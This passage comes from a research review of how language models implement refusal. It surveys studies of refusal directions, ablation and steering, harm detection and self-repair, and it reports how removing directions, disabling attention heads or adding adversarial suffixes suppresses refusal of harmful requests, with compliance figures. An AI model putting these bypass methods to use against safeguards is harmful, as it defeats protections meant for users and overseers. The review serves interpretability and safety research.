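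The switch comparison also understates the size of the intervention. Removal changes only one dimension of the activation, but it does so at every layer and token position rather than in one place. A model with 32 layers adds to the residual stream twice per layer, so on a 100-token prompt, removing the direction after each addition means editing the activations in 6,400 places. Many components could depend on that dimension for different reasons, and the intervention disables them all together.

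Removal sets the component to zero, which may not be a neutral value either. In the two-number example, the average harmless activation has a component of 1.2 along the direction. Removal lowers the average harmful activation's component by 6.2, when a reduction of 5 would bring it to the harmless level. For this reason, Ahmad and colleagues treat ablation as a dose whose size depends on how far the chosen value is from the component's normal value.

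Arditi and colleagues found that subtracting the vector at a single layer suppressed refusal about as well as removing it everywhere. On the 100-token prompt, that means 100 edits instead of 6,400, so the effect does not depend on intervening throughout the network. They also found that an altered model could still write standard refusal phrases when asked to, so removal had not just blocked those words. Neither finding rules out the possibility that several causes converge on the direction at or before that layer.

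### What the two tests can still establish

Biologists have had a similar dispute about genes and neurons. Gomez-Marin, in *Causal circuit explanations of behavior*, questions whether showing that a neural circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour explains it. Anderson and Sternberg (2019) defend the method in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, arguing that "necessary" and "sufficient" are shorthand for the results of two experiments and do not define the thing tested. Such experiments separate causes from correlates and show researchers where to look next.

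In one analogy, a car needs fuel, an accelerator and gears to move, so removing any of them stops it. Removal therefore cannot show how a part affects movement, and the experimenter also has to increase the part. A full tank makes the car no faster than a half-full one, so fuel only permits movement. The accelerator controls movement continuously, and the gears control it in steps.

Adding the refusal direction makes a model refuse more, even when the request is harmless. This shows that the direction is not merely necessary for refusal, a possibility that the removal result leaves open. But an experiment that adds the direction at only one strength cannot show whether refusal increases gradually or switches between two states. For that, the experimenter has to vary the strength.

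Anderson and Sternberg also warn that when researchers activate and silence a whole population of neurons, different neurons may produce the two effects. The same problem could arise when researchers remove a direction at every layer but add it at only one. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list a related assumption that such studies usually leave unstated, that an intervention does not activate a normally dormant parallel circuit. If adding the direction did activate one, the resulting refusals would be weak evidence of how the model refuses a real harmful request.

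In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as their main example of what such evidence can show. In their view, a successful intervention shows that changing the activations at that point changes refusal under the conditions tested. It does not show that the experimenter has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for new kinds of attack. They describe steering as finding a control handle, which may combine several concepts and may not be the only such handle.

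Arditi and colleagues also tested the refusal direction without editing activations, using an adversarial suffix, a string of text that makes a model comply when added to the end of a harmful request. The suffix reduced the component along the refusal direction to near the level seen on harmless requests, while random text of the same length did not. The attention heads that contributed most to the direction also shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. This suggests that at least one prompt-based attack acts on the same variable as the direct interventions, as the switch model predicts. However, the team studied only one suffix in one small Qwen model, and a layered refusal mechanism with a shared output path would show the same drop if the suffix disabled every detector.

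### Whether off and on are mirror images

If refusal were a single switch, turning it on should take about as small a change as turning it off. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, tested this with two-option multiple-choice questions. One version of each prompt told the model to answer, and the other told it to withhold the answer. They then copied residual-stream vectors from one run into the other, a method called activation patching.

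In Qwen2.5-7B, copying the answering run's vector into the withholding run at only the final position, in the most effective layers, made the model answer correctly every time. The reverse copy never produced an explicit refusal, and the model still answered correctly half the time. When Liu and colleagues made the reverse copy at the last three positions, correct answers fell to zero and explicit refusals rose to 84%. As a control, they replaced the instruction to withhold the answer with an instruction to give the wrong option. Copying at a single position then worked in both directions, so the asymmetry was not just a result of one instruction overriding another.

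They also averaged the differences between the two kinds of run to get a single direction. Adding it at half strength at one layer of Qwen2.5-7B stopped the model from answering, but the model did not reliably refuse until they quadrupled the strength, when explicit refusals reached 84%. In the larger 14B and 32B models, the differences were again concentrated along one direction, but adding or removing it had little effect on behaviour.

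The need to copy several positions is consistent with the 2024 result, because Arditi and colleagues added their vector at every position. The 14B and 32B results are a more serious problem for the idea of a single switch, since they show that a direction can distinguish answering from refusing without controlling either. But withholding a letter on instruction may not use the same mechanism as refusing a harmful request. Liu and colleagues found a similar asymmetry on harmful prompts, though only on a selected set that they describe as weaker evidence. The closest parallel may be Llama-2 with its default system prompt, which also told the model to decline. Removing one direction did not reliably undo the effect of that instruction.

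## Whether refusal has more than one direction

Subtracting one average from another yields one direction, so the method behind the single-direction result could not have revealed a second. Researchers who looked for more have found them, but their papers often treat three claims as one. The first is that an experimenter can find several directions that each control refusal. The second is that the model uses several when it refuses a real request. The third is that an intervention has to remove several to stop the model from refusing. The first claim has good support, but it doesn't imply either of the others.

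### Directions found by search

Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They started from a random vector and adjusted it step by step until removing it made the model answer harmful requests but left its answers to harmless ones unchanged, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, the resulting directions controlled refusal about as well as the averaged direction, and sometimes better. They also had smaller side effects. Removing the averaged direction lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on TruthfulQA from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing the optimised one lowered it to 56.7. The averaged direction therefore seems to carry some information that has little to do with refusal.

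Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone has several perpendicular basis directions and contains every mixture of them that uses no negative amounts. With two basis directions, it contains everything in the right angle between them. In a refusal cone, every direction has to control refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, and checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew, and this happened faster in small models. This may be because larger models have wider residual streams, with 5,120 numbers per position in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 compared with 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

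A single decision variable can produce a refusal cone, so finding a cone doesn't prove that a model has several refusal mechanisms. Suppose that the residual stream holds two numbers, and that a model refuses whenever 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second exceeds 3.5. A harmful request produces (3, 4), which scores 5, so the model refuses. Removing the first number leaves (0, 4), which scores 3.2, and removing the second leaves (3, 0), which scores 1.8. Either removal stops the refusal, as does removing any direction between the two. Adding enough of any of these directions to a harmless request causes a refusal, so they form a two-dimensional refusal cone even though the model decides using a single weighted sum.

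The same arithmetic would make large cones weaker. Perpendicular directions share the score, so in a cone with five basis directions, at least one accounts for no more than a fifth of it. Removing that direction alone would change little. One would expect a single score to produce the decline that Wollschläger and colleagues observed, but a model with only a few separate mechanisms might show it too.

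### Perpendicular directions can still interact

Removing one of two perpendicular directions does not immediately change the component along the other, but it can change that component in later layers. Suppose the residual stream has components (4, 1) along the two directions, and the next layer adds half of the first component to the second, giving (4, 3). If an experimenter sets the first component to zero before that layer, the stream holds (0, 1) and the layer adds nothing. The second component then stays at 1 instead of rising to 3.

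Wollschläger and colleagues found this effect in real models. They searched for a refusal direction perpendicular to the averaged one, and removing either direction weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence, which two directions pass if removing either one leaves the other just as strongly expressed in the activations at every layer. They measure expression by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

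With this requirement added to the search, they still found several refusal directions independent of the averaged direction and of each other. Each suppressed refusal more than a random direction did, though later ones tended to be weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together suppressed more refusals, and removing four had a larger effect than removing the averaged direction alone. Combining averaged directions from different layers produced no such gain. This is fairly strong evidence that interventions can affect refusal through more than one direction.

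Wollschläger and colleagues' work is weaker evidence about which routes the model normally uses. They showed that adding text to a prompt could reduce the component along one of the independent directions, and the model then complied 36% of the time. But they had optimised the text partly to reduce that component, so the result shows only that a prompt can affect it. They also acknowledge that they used the same target answers in every search for directions, which may have kept the directions from capturing fully distinct mechanisms.

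### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared 11 categories of refusal. They include hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice, requests too incomplete to answer, tasks the model lacks the ability to do, questions that treat the model as a person, and harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses. Joad's team computed an averaged direction for each category in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B.

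 (Faaiz Joad, of the Qatar Computing Research Institute, is the paper's first author.)

The directions differed between categories. In Gemma, two directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, an angle of roughly 53 to 66 degrees, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. Sampling error does not explain these differences, because directions computed from different prompts in the same category had an average similarity of at least 0.97. Directions for safety and content policy were more similar to one another than to those for missing information or missing abilities.

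Yet strengthening any of these directions had much the same effect. On a test set of 100 requests that called for refusal and 100 harmless ones, Gemma refused more of both as the strength increased. At the highest strength, it refused 92% to 100% of the requests that called for refusal and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones, depending on the direction. Any push strong enough to make a model refuse everything would produce this agreement, so results at lower strengths are more informative. At a strength of 30, the hate-speech direction made Gemma refuse 98% of the requests that called for refusal and 65% of the harmless ones. The direction for questions that treat the model as a person needed a strength of 60 to produce nearly the same rates, 100% and 66%. The directions need different strengths, but for a similar rate of correct refusals they produce almost the same rate of over-refusal, as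 the single-scale model predicts.

The choice of direction had a clearer effect on how the model refused. Gemma cited its limitations as an AI in all of its refusals along the direction for questions that treat it as a person, and said the request was unclear in 76% of those along the direction for incomplete requests. Llama and Qwen followed this pattern less closely and often gave safety reasons even along the first direction. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* describes a similar effect in Gemma, which already declined to answer questions about its own instructions. Adding a harm-related direction mostly left those refusals in place but raised the rate of safety vocabulary from 2.6 to 10.4 expressions per 100 tokens.

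Removing a direction separated the categories more clearly than adding one did. When Joad's team removed the safety direction, refusals on safety topics dropped steeply and over-refusal fell towards zero, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of requests in the four categories unrelated to safety.

The team also pooled requests from all 11 categories and measured the share of refusals that each removal reversed:

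| Direction removed | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety direction | 1.8% | 14.1% | 12.5% |
| Direction computed from all 11 categories | 81.1% | 69.5% | 87.1% |

The first row is hard to reconcile with the collapse of safety refusals in the other test, because about 65% of the pooled requests concerned safety or content policy. The second row matters more for the number of directions, because a single direction reversed most refusals of every kind once the team computed it from a broad enough mixture. Different kinds of refusal can therefore have different directions without an experimenter having to remove each one.

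### A shared core and specialised features

The team used sparse autoencoders to see why such different directions behave alike. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has its own direction and is inactive on most inputs, so researchers can often guess what it represents from the text that activates it. The dictionaries for Gemma had 16,384 features per layer.

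For each category, the team ranked features by how much more often they were active on harmful requests that the model refused than on harmless ones that it answered. They then compared the top 1,000 features across categories. Between 878 and 893 features appeared in all 11 lists, depending on the layer. The rest were specialised features that appeared in only some lists, such as those connected with legal disclaimers or with short replies that the model did not understand. On this account, the 11 directions combine mostly the same features in different proportions.

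The overlap may be somewhat inflated, because ten of the eleven categories drew their harmless requests from the same pool, and a feature that is rarely active on that pool has an advantage in all ten rankings. The labels are also uncertain. GPT-4 labelled the features using the prompts that activated them most, and it linked one feature to harmful public communications in the combined data but to unsupported file types or media in another set. Still, the shared features affect behaviour. Steering with the average direction of just ten top features raised refusal and over-refusal together, much as the original directions had, while random features had a much weaker effect.

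### Which directions the model uses

In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how a model changes when it learns to refuse. They trained Llama 3.1 8B further on adversarial prompts and compared its activations before and after. They then split this change into perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the change each explained.

The dominant direction predicted refusal well in the later layers, and harmful subject matter activated it most. Smaller directions responded to how a prompt framed its request, such as through a fictional setting or an assigned persona. When Pan and colleagues traced influence through the layers, the direction for fictional settings had a negative effect on the dominant direction, and the direction for personas had a slightly positive one. Removing one small direction took away the model's learned ability to refuse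 one family of adversarial prompts but left its refusal of other families intact. Also removing the dominant direction eliminated the refusal that the extra training had added.

This is some of the most direct evidence that a model uses several directions, because each one responds to ordinary features of a prompt and contributes to a later result. It also suggests a hierarchy, in which many signals raise or lower one dominant variable. However, the method detects only what the extra training changed, so it may miss directions that Llama already used to refuse plainly harmful requests. The training data also contained a few recognisable families of adversarial prompts, which may have led the model to learn a separate cue for each.

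### How many directions an intervention must remove

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many directions are needed to control refusal reliably. They defined this as the number up to which each extra direction helps and beyond which more add little. For refusals of harmful requests in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, a single direction could both induce and suppress refusal, and using up to five brought little improvement. Different methods of calculation also gave different directions that worked about equally well, so several directions can exist even when an intervention needs only one.

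By contrast, even five directions did not reliably control refusal when an instruction told the model to refuse everything, including harmless questions. Removing them hardly affected refusal in Llama and damaged the coherence of Qwen's answers. Removing the safety directions also did little to these refusals. This resembles the Llama-2 result, in which a system prompt preserved many refusals after one direction was removed. The parallel is imperfect, though, because one direction was still enough when Wang and colleagues told the model to refuse only harmful requests.

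The attempt with five directions may have failed because they were the wrong five, so it does not show that the model uses six or more. Wang and colleagues derived the directions from the text of refusals, not from the instruction that caused the refusals. They also intervened only in the middle third of the layers.

The best evidence that suppressing refusal can require removing several directions comes from larger reasoning models. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, estimated sets of refusal directions in Qwen 3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Removing one direction suppressed much of the refusal in the two smaller models but had far less effect in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models. In the 8-billion model, compliance was about 20% with one direction removed and 73% with five. In the 14-billion model, compliance was only 19% even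 with five removed. Removing random directions made no difference in either larger model.

The number of directions needed also depends on how researchers choose them. Five directions from Wollschläger and colleagues' method produced only 34% compliance in the same 8-billion-parameter model. In the opposite test, adding Winninger's first direction induced refusal, but adding the second soon made the output incoherent, and the third and fourth had almost no effect. These later directions may support refusal without being able to start it, or removing them may disturb something else that refusal depends on. Piras, Mura and colleagues (2026), in *SOM Directions Are Better than One*, also report that removing several directions suppresses refusal more than removing one, but this doesn't show that removing several is necessary.

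### Many directions, one decision

A defender of the switch view can again reply that each direction carries a different reason for refusing and that these signals meet at one point. Representational independence is compatible with this, because two signals can both affect a third without affecting each other.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* supports this reply. It used 213 sets of prompts matched in topic and format but differing in whether the model should refuse, and why. The directions for knowledge refusals and safety refusals had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. Signals specific to each reason stayed small through most of the network and separated sharply only in the last layers. The paper calls this pattern "commit-then-specify" because the model commits to refusing before it settles on the reason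 it will give. The two types of refusal were not interchangeable, though. A classifier trained to detect safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58% to 63% on safety refusals. Most of this evidence concerns how activations are arranged, which is less direct than showing that a single variable controls the decision to refuse.

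*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* gives evidence for separate refusal circuits. Removing features associated with harmful content cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55%, measured by counting refusal phrases, but left refusals of questions about the model's own instructions at 100%. Removing features associated with those questions cut refusals of them to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. The two sets of features also took effect at different depths in the model, which the paper interprets as evidence of two circuits rather than two detectors feeding one shared mechanism.

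That inference seems too strong. Two detectors could finish at different depths and still feed the same mechanism. In the latest layer tested, removing the harm features also weakened refusal of the other questions, which we would expect if the final stage were shared. The experiment used only 10 to 20 prompts per category, and much of the drop to 35% reflected a change from formal refusals to deflections. The selective effects are good evidence that refusal has different inputs, but they do not show whether those inputs feed a shared mechanism.

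### When the model reasons before answering

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought, a passage of working, before they answer. This gives refusal another place to persist, because the model reads its own reasoning as it writes the answer. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tested this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 100 harmful requests, all of which it normally refused. They steered the model away from refusal along one direction and varied the reasoning text that it had in front of it:

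| Reasoning text | Steering during the answer | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0% |
| Original | Yes | 39% |
| None | Yes | 70% |
| Written under steering | No | 48% |
| Written under steering | Yes | 94% |

Steering reversed only 39% of refusals when the original reasoning was left in place, but 70% when it was removed, so the reasoning had apparently been helping to maintain refusal. Part of the increase might come from removing the reasoning itself, since Yang and colleagues report no test that removed it without steering. Reasoning written under steering still produced 48% compliance after the steering had stopped.

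The combined result fits a pure switch poorly. Steering the answer alone gave 39% and changing the reasoning alone gave 48%, so if neither helped the other, the two together should reach at most 87%, but they reached 94%. This is modest evidence, because the excess is only seven requests in one model and the rates may come from different layers. The result is consistent with either pressures that add up on one scale or two partly separate mechanisms that produce refusal.

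However, the reasoning is not a fully independent safeguard, because the same activations help produce it. When Yang and colleagues steered the model along one direction from the start, both the reasoning and the answer changed, and compliance reached 94%. When Winninger removed one direction in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, the model also wrote new reasoning, but compliance was only about 20%. The studies used different interventions and scoring, and Winninger counted an answer as compliance only if it contained harmful information. Even so, the gap is large enough that neither result should be generalized to all reasoning models.

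## From recognising harm to declining the request

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise that it is harmful and then decline it. If different parts of the network do these two jobs, the model can recognise the harm and still fail to decline. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this in Llama and Qwen models. Refusal may therefore have stages, but they protect a model only if one stage can compensate when another fails.

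### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Zhao and colleagues read the model's activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after a few formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn.

Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so harm and refusal are easiest to tell apart when the model makes a mistake. Harmful requests that the model answered looked like other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but like answered harmless requests at the end of the prompt. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. The end of the instruction therefore seems to reflect whether the request is harmful, and the end of the prompt whether the model will refuse.

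Subtracting averages at the two positions gives a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. In Llama-2 their cosine similarity was only about 0.1, yet adding either one made models refuse harmless requests. To separate their roles, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. They then changed one direction at a time, with these typical results:

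| Request | Change | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Add harmfulness direction | No | Certainly |
| Harmless | Add refusal direction | No | No |
| Harmful | Subtract harmfulness direction | Certainly | No |
| Harmful | Add refusal direction | Certainly | No |

The second row is weak evidence by itself, because "No" is the correct answer and pushing the model towards refusal might also make that word more likely. The fourth row is more useful, because the answer should have stayed "Certainly" if the refusal direction made requests seem more harmful. Instead, the direction seems to make negative replies more likely whatever the request. In the comments on the team's post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The team agreed that the direction may work at a shallow level, by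 eliciting words that express refusal.

Some adversarial prompts lowered the refusal signal but left much of the harmfulness signal in place. *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* also reports that probes, small classifiers that read intermediate activations, detected harm-related signals with up to 99% accuracy, and that these signals persisted when the model complied. Models can also fail earlier, by only weakly recognising harm. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) found that, across languages, some unsafe answers followed a weak harm signal, while others followed a clear signal that did not trigger refusal.

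High probe accuracy is hard to interpret without careful controls. Frank found that probes for politically sensitive content could reach 100% accuracy, but so could probes trained on randomly shuffled labels. He could tell them apart only by testing them on a category they had not seen in training, where the probes trained on real labels scored 91% to 100% and the others fell to chance. Measuring harm at the end of the instruction can also mislead. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the identity of the instruction's last token explained the harm readings in 71 of 75 training runs. If harmful and harmless examples tend to end differently, a supposed harm signal could partly reflect punctuation.

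Zhao and colleagues' interventions are stronger evidence than the probes, because changing the harmfulness direction changed the answers. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* reports that harmfulness directions taken from late in pretraining steered the finished chat model modestly, while those from any stage of post-training steered it much more effectively. Pretraining may therefore give the model some representation of harm, which post-training then links more closely to refusal.

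### A gate and its amplifiers

The gate and amplifiers that Frank traced may connect recognising harm to declining the request. In Qwen3-8B, a signal for sensitive content forms at layers 15 and 16. The gate is a single attention head in layer 17, and the main amplifiers are in layers 22 and 23. The gate attends to the sensitive word in a prompt, while the amplifiers attend mostly to formatting and position tokens. We would expect this if the amplifiers respond to a signal already in the residual stream rather than to the request itself.

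Frank identified the gate by activation interchange, which uses pairs of prompts with the same sentence structure but different content, one sensitive and one ordinary. The model first wrote a short answer to the ordinary prompt, and Frank then measured the probability the model assigned to that answer after each prompt. The answer was less probable after the sensitive prompt, and an account of the circuit has to explain this gap.

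For the necessity test, he ran the sensitive prompt but replaced one head's activations with those it had produced on the ordinary prompt. Necessity is the share of the gap that this closes. For the sufficiency test, he ran the ordinary prompt with the head's activations from the sensitive one. Sufficiency is the size of the resulting shift as a share of the gap. If the ordinary answer had an improbability score of 5 after the sensitive prompt and 1 after the ordinary one, the gap would be 4. Replacing the activations of a head with 1.13% necessity would then lower the score of 5 by only about 0.045.

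That was the gate's necessity in Qwen, and its sufficiency was 0.34%. These effects are tiny but unlikely to be noise, since none of 10,000 randomised versions of the data produced a joint effect as large. However, Frank ran the interchange on only ten of the model's 1,152 heads, chosen by an earlier screen, so a stronger gate could exist elsewhere.

He then used knockout to test whether later heads depend on the gate. He set the gate's output to zero, ran the model again and measured how much each later head contributed directly to refusal words. Five of the six later heads he tested in Qwen became weaker. The other two models gave similar results:

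| Model | Prompts | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Politically sensitive questions | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Harmful requests | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Harmful requests | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

The Qwen result may have little bearing on refusal of harmful requests. Its prompts concerned subjects censored in China, and Qwen often gave evasive or slanted answers without refusing. An automated check counted 9 refusals among 120 answers, while two human raters counted 22 and 44.

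The word "gate" may also suggest too much control. In a check on 20 Qwen prompt pairs, disabling the gate weakened the later signal by about 10.5% on average, compared with 3.9% for random heads at similar depths. Feed-forward networks also accounted for about 23% of the direct contribution to the signal in the main Qwen test.

The effect on written answers was smaller still. Frank tested groups of heads in Phi-4-mini, first with automated scoring and later with human raters, who did not know which heads he had altered. The table shows how many responses were refusals:

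| Heads targeted | Automated scoring | Human scoring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 of 30 | 33 of 33 |
| Gate head | 30 of 30 | 32 of 33 |
| Five heads in the gate's layer | 28 of 30 | 30 of 33 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | not tested | 30 of 33 |
| Ten heads across several layers | not tested | 8 of 33 |
| 26 heads across several layers | 18 of 30 | 14 of 33 |

Two raters agreed on 194 of the 198 human-scored responses, so the fall to 8 refusals is probably not a scoring error. In Gemma, even the broadest intervention reduced refusals from 30 to 29 out of 30.

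Simple addition can produce almost the same pattern as the Phi results without redundancy, in which other heads take over when one fails. Suppose that the log-odds of refusing are 5, and that each of ten heads contributes 0.6. With all ten working, the model refuses 99.3% of the time. Removing one head lowers the log-odds to 4.4 and the refusal rate to 98.8%. Removing five lowers them to 2 and 88%, and removing all ten lowers them to −1 and 27%. Removing the first few heads barely changes the refusal rate because the model starts far above log-odds of 0, where it would refuse half the time.

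Other models also spread refusal over many components. Frank screened nine more models, with up to 72 billion parameters, and found candidate heads with necessities of only 1.0% to 4.7%. In all four pairs of smaller and larger models from the same generation, the most influential head had less effect in the larger model. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) likewise found that no single attention head or attention layer in a small model selectively stopped refusal when removed.

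### The point of commitment

If refusal has stages, there may be a layer after which changing the model's representation of harm no longer changes its answer. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, looked for such a layer in Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most layers contain many feed-forward networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them.

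Sarvam refuses harmful requests less reliably in Indian languages than in English, even though it apparently detects harm in both. At layer 11, the harmfulness directions for English and the Indian languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. The change in activations that accompanied refusal was almost perpendicular to the harmfulness direction at every layer, and it was about six times as large at the last layer as at layer 11. The experts most associated with harm overlapped considerably between languages at layer 11 but hardly at all by the last layer. The model may therefore use a shared mechanism to recognise harm across languages but different mechanisms to act on it.

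Kompella and Mahajan steered along the harmfulness direction at layer 10. When they did this in a single pass through the network, a refusal word became more likely at that layer, but the effect had vanished by the last one. When they repeated the push at every token the model wrote, it refused 65% of the harmful requests that it had previously answered, and only 4% of harmless ones. A random direction of the same strength reversed about 13%. They then varied the layer:

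| Layer steered | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests now refused | 87% | 93% | 80% | 47% | 29% |

They conclude that the model commits to refusing or complying at around layers 11 and 12. The fall in the table supports this, but the cut-off is not sharp, since steering at layer 14 still reversed more than a quarter of the answers. Some of the fall may come from scale, because a push of fixed size has less effect where activations are larger. The need to repeat the push at every token suggests that the model does not decide in a single pass. It writes out its reasoning first, and the harm signal can affect the answer again at each new token.

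The commitment point also depends on what the model has to produce. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* compared open questions about hazardous subjects with multiple-choice versions that asked for only a letter. The models often refused the open questions but almost never the multiple-choice ones. The team tracked how each answer formed with a tuned lens, a small trained module that turns the activations at each layer into a prediction of the next token. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the first word of a refusal rose gradually between layers 11 and 25 on open questions. On multiple-choice questions, the probability of the correct letter rose steeply between layers 15 and 18, while the probability of refusal stayed near zero. Qwen3-8B showed the same contrast at later layers.

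The instruction to give only a letter caused most of the drop in refusals. In Llama, adding it to questions that the model usually refused lowered the probability of a refusal word from about 50% to 5%. The multiple-choice versions also had only about a third of the open versions' cosine similarity to the refusal direction, close to the level of harmless prompts. Much of the refusal signal never appeared, so the format did not simply override a refusal that had already formed.

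To test whether the two responses compete, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* then disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. In Llama, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 77% to 65%, and that of a refusal word rose from under 1% to about 5%. Because probabilities must sum to 1, some of the lost probability would have gone to refusal anyway, but a proportional share would have raised it only to about 1.2%. The additional increase suggests that these heads were suppressing refusal. The result did not recur in Qwen, and Llama still chose a letter most of the time with the heads disabled.

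### Stages in series and routes in parallel

If a model can decline a harmful request only by first recognising the harm, the two stages are in series, and a failure in either one prevents refusal. The extra stage then adds a point of failure and no protection. Parallel mechanisms would all have to fail before the model complied. A harm signal that persists while the model complies is a second safeguard only if something acts on it.

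Developers could build safeguards that act on the model's internal harm signal. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that reads this signal directly. On one class of adversarial prompts to Qwen2, it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier. The detector is a parallel safeguard outside the model's own refusal process. *HARC* (2026) instead uses fine-tuning to couple the harmfulness and refusal directions, which strengthens the step from recognising harm to refusing within the model.

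The best evidence of a bottleneck in the series comes from *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026). It traced a small set of connections, at most about 1% of the candidates, that influence the refusal direction at layer 15. Disabling this set lowered the log-odds of refusing from 4.9 to −9.7, while disabling random sets of the same size barely changed them. With the connections still disabled, restoring only the component along the refusal direction at layer 15, which is one number per token, brought the log-odds back to 4.1, recovering 94% of the loss. The connections therefore affected refusal almost entirely through that component.

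The method probably favoured this result because it selected connections for their effect on that same number, so a parallel route that bypassed layer 15's refusal direction would not have scored highly. The paper does not claim that all refusal is one-dimensional. Still, removing the direction at layer 15 alone lowered the log-odds of refusal to −4.1, a probability of about 2%, so any route around it was too weak to preserve refusal on these prompts.

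*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) adds that removing the direction from any tested layer onward eliminated refusal, even when it was removed only at the final layer. Evidently, refusal still depends on the direction in later layers, whatever the earlier layers have done. The final-layer result may mean only that the intervention blocked the first word of a refusal, but this objection is weaker for earlier layers.

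Frank's gate does not fit a strict series, because disabling it weakened later heads without stopping refusal. Instead, several components of his circuit seem to add to a shared total, and some of these components depend partly on others. This is closer to the single-scale model than to a set of layers, although separate detectors could still act before the components he tested.

### Does refusal repair itself?

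Self-repair is the difference between the expected and actual damage from an ablation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* gives the example of an attention head that adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word. If removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2, other components have made up the remaining 0.3.

The clearest case comes from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, completing sentences with the right name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the three heads that mainly supply the name. The correct name's lead in score over its rival fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight other heads roughly tripled their contribution. When the researchers held those eight heads at their normal output to prevent this, the lead fell by a further 0.57. Removing both groups did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals added together. This excess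 can't come from the kind of saturation in the ten-head example, because the researchers measured scores, not the share of correct answers.

Ahmad and colleagues propose that heads oppose a signal all along, rather than lying dormant as backups until it is lost, and even this case may be an example. In the same circuit, seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach responded in proportion to the lost signal, and all seven were already opposing that signal before it was removed.

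Some parts of a model suppress refusal, too. Kompella and Mahajan found that in Sarvam's last layer, the experts push towards refusal while the attention heads push against it. Halving the attention output made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, with little loss of general fluency. A second mixture-of-experts model had a similar opposition between components. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) also identified attention heads that suppress refusal in reasoning models, and disabling 3% of these heads cut harmful answers to below 10%. If such heads respond to the refusal signal, they would suppress refusal less after an ablation weakened that signal, and refusal would seem to recover even without a backup mechanism.

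Direct evidence of self-repair in refusal is thin. The best hint comes from Frank's knockout results, where one later head in each model grew stronger after he disabled the gate. The increase offset about 31% of the combined fall in the other tested heads in Qwen, 10% in Phi and 23% in Gemma. In Phi, that head was the one he describes as the top amplifier. But he tested only a few selected heads and did not hold them at their normal output to see whether refusal fell further. The increases could be backup, relaxed opposition or a side effect of altering the network.

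Other results that look like repair are no clearer. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, removing the refusal direction at every layer lowered the log-odds to −12.6, compared with −4.1 when it was removed only at layer 15. Components at other layers must therefore write to the direction, but they might also do so in an undamaged model. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, deflections replaced some formal refusals. These might come from a second mechanism or from a weaker signal in the original one.

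A proper test would repeat Gong and colleagues' procedure on harmful requests by disabling the main contributors to refusal and then preventing the suspected backups from responding. Training can apparently create self-repair. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) describes earlier work in which defensive fine-tuning taught models to rebuild refusal after the refusal direction is removed.

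## How refusal changes as an internal signal is strengthened or weakened

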